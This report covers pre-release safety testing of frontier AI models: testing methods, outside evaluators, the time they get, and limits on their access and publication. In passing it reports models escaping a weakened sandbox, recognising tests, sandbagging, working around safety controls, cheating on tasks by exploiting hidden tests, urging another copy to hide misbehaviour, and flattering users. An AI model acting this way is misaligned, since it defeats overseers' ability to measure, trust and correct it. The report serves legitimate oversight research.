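# Limits of Testing and Regulation for Advanced AI Models Under Competitive Release Pressure

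## How is an advanced AI model tested before release, and by whom?

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for safety before releasing it to the public. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computers or designing pathogens, and for harmful behavior, such as lying or sabotaging a task. They do most of this testing themselves, but also give early access to some nonprofits, private firms, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Depending on the results, a developer may add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or postpone its release. When the model comes out, the developer often publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities and its safety tests.

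The basic unit of testing is the evaluation, in which testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers then fix what they can and test the model again before deciding whether to release it.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes four testing methods that differ considerably in cost. The cheapest is an automated question set, in which a second AI model grades the answers against marking schemes that experts wrote. Agent tests give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only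 existing tools, such as internet search. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they do not resemble real use, but human studies take too long to run for every danger.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on 1,829 software flaws that others had already found and published, to see how many it could find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Testers often switch safeguards off for such work because a refusal can look like an inability to answer.

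A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance. For the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A model with excellent hacking skills could score zero on this evaluation by leaving the tasks undone, so a capability score cannot replace a propensity score.

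Capability tests mislead when a model performs below its ability, and propensity tests mislead when it behaves differently under test than in real use. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Deceptive behaviour is the propensity that worries testers most. The term covers a model that lies to users or testers, hides abilities, conceals sabotage, or behaves well only when someone is watching. Hiding abilities during a test is called sandbagging, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as intentional underperformance by a model that detects a test. These terms describe what a model does, whether or not it has anything like a human motive. Bad results do not always point to a hidden plan. Alex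 Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

### One release, step by step

Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how the parts of the testing process fit together. The account below follows the model's *System Card* (2026). Other companies organise the work differently, and Anthropic has since changed parts of its own process.

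Developers first train a model at length on text from the internet and other sources, which gives it its general abilities, and then train it to act as an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic tested several checkpoints that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without safeguards or training against harmful answers, and the final release candidate.

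Some of the checkpoints did better on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better at hacking or working alone. Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score that any checkpoint reached in each area. This is the cautious choice, because the combined profile may be more dangerous than any single version of the model. It also means that a score in a system card may not belong to the released model, although Anthropic's default was to report results for that version.

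Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were using the model. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, and it often starts well before any public release. The assessment of the model's behaviour included reports from this use and from a pilot with outside users who had opted in, alongside the formal tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs tested the model's behaviour, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part in the work on biology and hacking. Other outside organisations ran a few of the general performance benchmarks. Anthropic ran the evaluations for which the card lists no external tester.

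Anthropic's biology and cyber teams, with a new team called Takeoff Intel, wrote a report on what the model could do. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. The report and the critique went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, who decided which of Anthropic's numbered tiers of protection the model needed. They chose AI Safety Level 3, and the company released the model with that tier's safeguards.

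The assessment depended heavily on judgement. For example, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which would have triggered further requirements. Lower benchmark scores would have easily ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The company promised to publish a separate report shortly after the launch on the risk of sabotage by the model.

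Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it. A model with bad aims could in principle use such work to tamper with its own tests. The company judged the risk small, partly because its training methods were unlikely to produce such aims and partly because it had found no evidence of them. The second reason is weaker because some of that evidence would have had to come through the same software.

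The system card, more than 200 pages long, accompanied the release. By September, Anthropic had split its reporting between a card for each release and a periodic risk report on all its models, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. For models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic may now skip expensive work such as uplift trials. Anthropic still ran most tests itself. By then, monitoring of internal deployment was also producing findings. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, it caught the model working around safety controls to finish a user's task.

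OpenAI also combines internal and outside work. Some outside groups run their own evaluations on early checkpoints, while others review the company's methods. For example, OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss model, which anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so the company asked them to criticise the design and changed the training procedure in response. Individual specialists also try models on problems from their own field and score how much they help. According to Business Standard, Google DeepMind pairs automated tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams.

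### The outside testers

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Four organisations appear repeatedly in the leading developers' system cards.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. It is funded mostly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models, and it has disclosed that such benefits encourage a cordial relationship with the companies.

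Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024. Philanthropy paid for much of its early work, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that it had raised money from investors to build monitoring products, which it planned to sell to AI developers among others, and that philanthropy would continue to support some of its research.

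The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department, which gives it more public money than most testers could raise. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release to see, among other things, whether they can help with cyberattacks, have weak safeguards, or can evade human control.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, focuses on testing models for abilities that affect national security. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

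None of these bodies certifies a model as safe. The AI Security Institute judged early on that the science was too young to certify safety, and that an independent test gives a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. Outsiders can still check a company's claims and find problems its own staff missed.

### Who sets the pass mark

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which test results call for which safeguards. METR, an organization that tests models, worked out an early version in which a company ties its planned protections to a model's measured abilities. Many developers then adopted similar policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

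A typical framework describes a dangerous ability and attaches consequences to it. In September 2026, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, so it filtered the model's answers in real time, controlled who could bypass the filters, and secured the model itself against theft. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

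The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. An outside tester can disagree, but under the framework its findings are evidence for the company to weigh. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each model and then makes an impressionistic judgement, without stating what higher number would have changed the answer. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good, but he objected to the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle the dispute.

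### Where the gaps lie

This system has five kinds of weakness: time, access, validity, timing and legal force. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testers may get days where they once had weeks. Their access can also be narrow, and they often share a single connection to the model with a cap on how much each can use it. It is doubtful that a result holds outside the test if the model can recognise an evaluation, or if the tests have become too easy to separate one level of danger from the next.

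Even with months to test, an evaluator could examine the wrong version of a model or examine it too late. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught several recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House committing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commitment was voluntary, which leaves open what happens if a developer declines outside testing.

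## How much time do outside testers get?

Developers decide how much time outside testers get with a new model. Where the dates are public, testing since late 2024 has lasted between three working days and about three weeks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was reportedly tested for six months, and some of its testers have since complained about how little time they get with its successors.

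In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. According to TechBriefly's account of the story, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 said that the company had been more careful when the technology mattered less. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that OpenAI was also putting fewer resources into the work.

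Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also pointed to its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The point about automation is partly right, because software now does work that people once did by hand. In November 2025, for example, METR used GPT-5 to search 385 test runs of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for signs of cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff reviewed them and confirmed cheating in 14. The same method had caught 95% of a set of known cheating cases. But automation helps little with studies that need human volunteers, and it is poor at finding problems nobody thought to look for.

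Axios reported in July 2026 that testers were still complaining about short testing windows. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the fact that testing is voluntary. He said companies do not have to give testers access, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers therefore have little leverage to ask for more time. Axios did not name the models, so the complaint is hard to check against published dates.

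### The published windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, has the fullest collection of dates. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the post, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it and advised readers to consult the original documents. The table below relies on the testers' and developers' own documents for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for Claude Opus 5.5, and for the British and Apollo tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Most other rows rely on passages miclchen quoted from such documents, so they are somewhat less certain.

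METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long the access lasted. Anthropic gave UK AISI no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Length of access or testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Six months, by testers' account; recruiting began in August 2022 | Financial Times, via TechBriefly; OpenAI, via miclchen |
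| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Google DeepMind, via miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks before launch, inferred from dates | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR, via miclchen |
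| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI and METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; access began four weeks before release | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or slightly less | Anthropic, via miclchen |
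| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Unpublished; first checkpoint 12 days before release | Anthropic |
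| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Unpublished | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR (2026) |

Testing time has grown in some cases and shrunk in others. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with Anthropic's models rose from about a week in early 2025 to 10 business days in September 2026. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6.

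The institute was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1 more because it is outside the United States than because the release was rushed. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but ITPro did not report how long that test lasted.

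The six months for GPT-4 are an awkward baseline because they seem to cover OpenAI's whole programme of testing with outside experts, while most later figures cover one organisation's access. Still, most of the later windows are short by the standard in European guidance that the industry helped write, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Among the later models in the table, only GPT-5 clearly had that long between a tester's first access and release, and METR's evaluation took three of those four weeks.

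The o3 figures also fit poorly with the Financial Times story, in which some testers said they had less than a week. METR reported three weeks. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have given some groups more time than others. OpenAI's figure of 15 days may be the same period as METR's three weeks, if the company was counting working days.

Many testing windows are unpublished. The only entry for Google DeepMind is vague and almost three years old. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two evaluations of individual models for 2026, compared with six in partnership with developers in 2025. However, METR also carried out two wider risk assessments in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the unpublished windows were longer or shorter than the published ones.

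Testers may also work for less time than they have access to a model. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than those dates suggest. UK AISI also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, although it later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

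### Inside a two-week test

METR's dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how short two weeks can be for outside testers. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and access to the model's chain of thought the next day. METR sent back questions about the model and OpenAI's practices. It received a second checkpoint on November 7 and answers to its most important questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI said the second checkpoint was the final one.

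A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent the company a preliminary report on November 14 and published the final one on November 19. METR collected all the results in the report after the warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. It therefore had about two days to collect the new results before sending the preliminary report, and about a week before publication.

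Much of the work in such a test is checking whether the scores are meaningful. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. The plausible range for that task length was 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR then read through failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

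METR left some checks incomplete. It compared its agent software with OpenAI's to see whether a different set-up would make the model more capable, but infrastructure problems kept it from running both on exactly the same tasks. It also looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and said it hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

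Despite these gaps, METR was fairly comfortable concluding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of the kinds it studied. It was asking whether the model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, and its other evidence also suggested that it was. That evidence included assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. Two weeks may be enough to tell whether a model fits a familiar trend, but they are a weaker basis for ruling out a new kind of danger.

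METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which lasted 10 business days, was also narrow. METR used five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to establish whether the model was likely to deceive or sabotage.

### What more time would change

The story about GPT-4's testers is the most direct evidence that time matters, but it is weak. A newspaper got it from unnamed people, and TechBriefly's account does not say which abilities the testers found. The model was also a large advance on anything available when testing began, so testers had much to learn about it. A long window helps most when testers are exploring a model this way, noticing something odd and following it up. Testers who run a fixed set of questions may learn little in the second month that they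 did not learn in the first week.

More time also helps testers find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the misbehaviour happens once in 10,000 runs, a tester who completes 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance.

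Rates this low matter in practice. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of a model, as described above, and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. A tester limited to 1,000 runs a day would need about a month to complete 30,000. The developer could help as much by raising that limit tenfold as by extending the testing window from three days to a month.

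Extra testing time helps much less if nobody runs the right test. On April 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o strikingly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a review published that May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The company thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based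 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. Longer hands-on use might have turned the testers' vague unease into a clear finding, and OpenAI later said it would add an optional early trial phase for some users. But OpenAI already had a warning when it decided to release the update. To prevent the mistake, it needed a test for sycophancy or more willingness to delay a release because of its testers' impressions. The case is also weak evidence about how much time outsiders get with new models, because it involved an update to an existing model and mostly internal testing.

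The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 fall between these cases. UK AISI found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research in its three days of testing, but it cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might sabotage such work extremely rarely. More days would have helped with both problems. The institute also warned that the model might wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the test. Repeating similar scenarios for a month would not rule out either possibility.

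Apollo ran into the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. With more time, Apollo might have reached a conclusion, but only if it had also found a way to make its tests harder for the model to recognise as tests.

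Designing a good test can take far longer than running it. UK AISI spent five months building and securing its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An extra two weeks with a finished model would not have given the institute time to build another test like it. The institute would need steady funding to do that, and perhaps early notice of what the next model could do.

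Testers also need to finish early enough for the developer to act on their findings. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its release, shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before publishing the final report. Those gaps leave time to adjust a filter or delay a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. Outside testers' findings have led Anthropic to change its safeguards, and a tester who starts after launch can't help improve them before the public can use the model, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out.

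METR does not expect the usual pre-release window to be long enough to answer some questions. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, and it was somewhat reassured that these faults were easy to see. If a later model showed far fewer of them, METR would have to work out whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. It argued that outsiders cannot determine this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

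## What are outside testers allowed to see and publish?

Few outside testers get access as deep as METR wants. Most see a new model only through an API, which lets them send it tasks and read its responses. A developer can also let them read the model's chain of thought, give them a version that does not refuse requests, show them internal documents, or let them work in its offices. Testers learn more with each addition, but a leak would also do the developer more harm, so developers set conditions on what testers may publish. Those conditions varied widely during 2026, even for a single tester.

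### What each kind of access reveals

API access is enough to measure many abilities and catch some misbehaviour. For example, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. But through an API, testers see only how a model handles their own tasks, not how the developer trained it or what it has done inside the company. The usage caps described above also limit how many tasks they can run.

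Reading a model's chain of thought can help a tester work out why it did something. For example, a model that fails a task on purpose (sandbagging) may give the same wrong answer as one that lacks the skill. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to its models' reasoning for this purpose, and wrote that some cases of sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there. The method depends on the model not leaving suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, which it may learn to do if a developer penalises them during training. METR viewed it as a positive that OpenAI avoids such training, but a tester who has only API access cannot confirm this.

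A version without safety refusals lets testers separate what the model can do from how well its safeguards work. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. This access is also riskier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that hacking tests reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The company now applies extra precautions wherever outside partners run such tests with their own software.

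Testers who see internal documents can check the developer's argument as well as its model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also shared its internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey.

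METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR could not have found these faults by testing the model. But a reviewer in this position still starts from evidence the developer has selected. Likewise, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it knew about the incidents it considered from inside OpenAI because the company had shared them. These included attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

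Testers need internal data and conversations with staff to answer questions about a developer as a whole, such as whether AI is speeding up its research.

### Three sets of terms

METR worked under quite different terms in three projects with developers in 2026. The table draws on its own descriptions of them.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Claude Opus 5.5, September | Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November |
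|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API to the final model, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version; answers to a questionnaire | API for 10 business days | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks |
| Payment to METR | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
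| Control of the text | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it | METR drafted it, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off | METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's post for confidential information and leave its conclusions about risk alone. The review did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions, and METR considered such reviews very reasonable. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

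The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define confidential information to include unreleased models, everything those models produce, and the tester's own work. Testers need written approval before they publish research. One excerpt exempts results obtained on a version that OpenAI has released to the public, but not on versions it has kept private. This limits the exemption because testers often work on early checkpoints or on versions without safeguards.

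OpenAI seems to have used these powers sparingly in at least one case. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR's 2025 public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 before it appeared in the company's system card. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote in the card that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of the company's development for a sustained period, and that external testing was consistent with this. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think outsiders had checked more than they had.

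Six weeks later, the nonprofit METR published a far deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had shown METR data on several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

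METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

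Even so, readers could see where information was missing. Earlier in the year, METR had run a risk assessment in which companies could withdraw at any point and redact any non-public information about themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentioned redactions only when METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some supporting details without noting the omission. By November, METR was describing every redaction important to its findings.

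### Why developers hold information back

Developers mainly justify these limits by citing trade secrets, security and the danger of the information itself, reasons that often overlap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, were commercially sensitive.

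Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

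This is a serious argument, because a technique that speeds up one company's research would probably speed up another's. But Anthropic would want to keep the technique from its competitors even if it posed no danger, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more for a particular redaction. METR has seen the evidence and can at least partly judge, so it matters whether a tester may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

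Outside testing also creates a security risk, because testers have access to unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and a thief could steal that access from them instead of from the developer. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI requires strict security measures before it gives testers its more sensitive kinds of access.

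Trade secrets cause the most trouble because they are often the evidence a tester needs. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies and evaluators had clashed over information both valuable as intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* recounts that Reuters had also found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Another source said Anthropic later became more open.

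### Dependence and scarce resources

Testers negotiate these terms from a weak position because developers grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this for limited API access, the expense of testing and short testing windows. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters threatens the reviewers' independence.

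METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May, and by the autumn it had more access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator. This is some evidence against the worry that developers will cut off testers who criticise them, though it covers only one developer and one well-known tester. It is harder to know whether other testers have softened their findings to keep their access, since they would have little reason to admit it.

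Money can also make testers dependent on the developer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as help with the cost of using its models, and never ties it to the results. Some assessors decline, including METR, which refuses a fee. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still relies on free access.

Harder tests need more computing power, which is expensive, and they can also have less obvious costs. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI developer dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

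METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. With that money it can hire more people and pay for more tests, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or to a developer's records.

### Working inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's own commitment to do so as voluntary and unilateral. Amodei now wants AI legislation to include embedded evaluators.

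On October 14, METR set out its approach to risk assessment and asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on its access. METR wants to use this access to study a developer's internal incidents and find out whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. It would also examine whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.

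Anthropic published an update on its evaluators the next day. Six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff could share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture (their internal design) remained off limits.

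Under this agreement, METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae reported that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The November study of Anthropic's research was a separate project that began before this arrangement, so it is not a fair test of the new terms. If the categories are as narrow as Anthropic says, METR's embedded team should be able to publish more of its evidence. Much depends on whether the categories include details about training and computing power, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

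Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. NDTV reported that Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

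Anthropic has said that a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio's terms do not currently meet the last condition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on, while six people at an AI company may spend most of their time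 keeping up with its internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about communication with outside testers.

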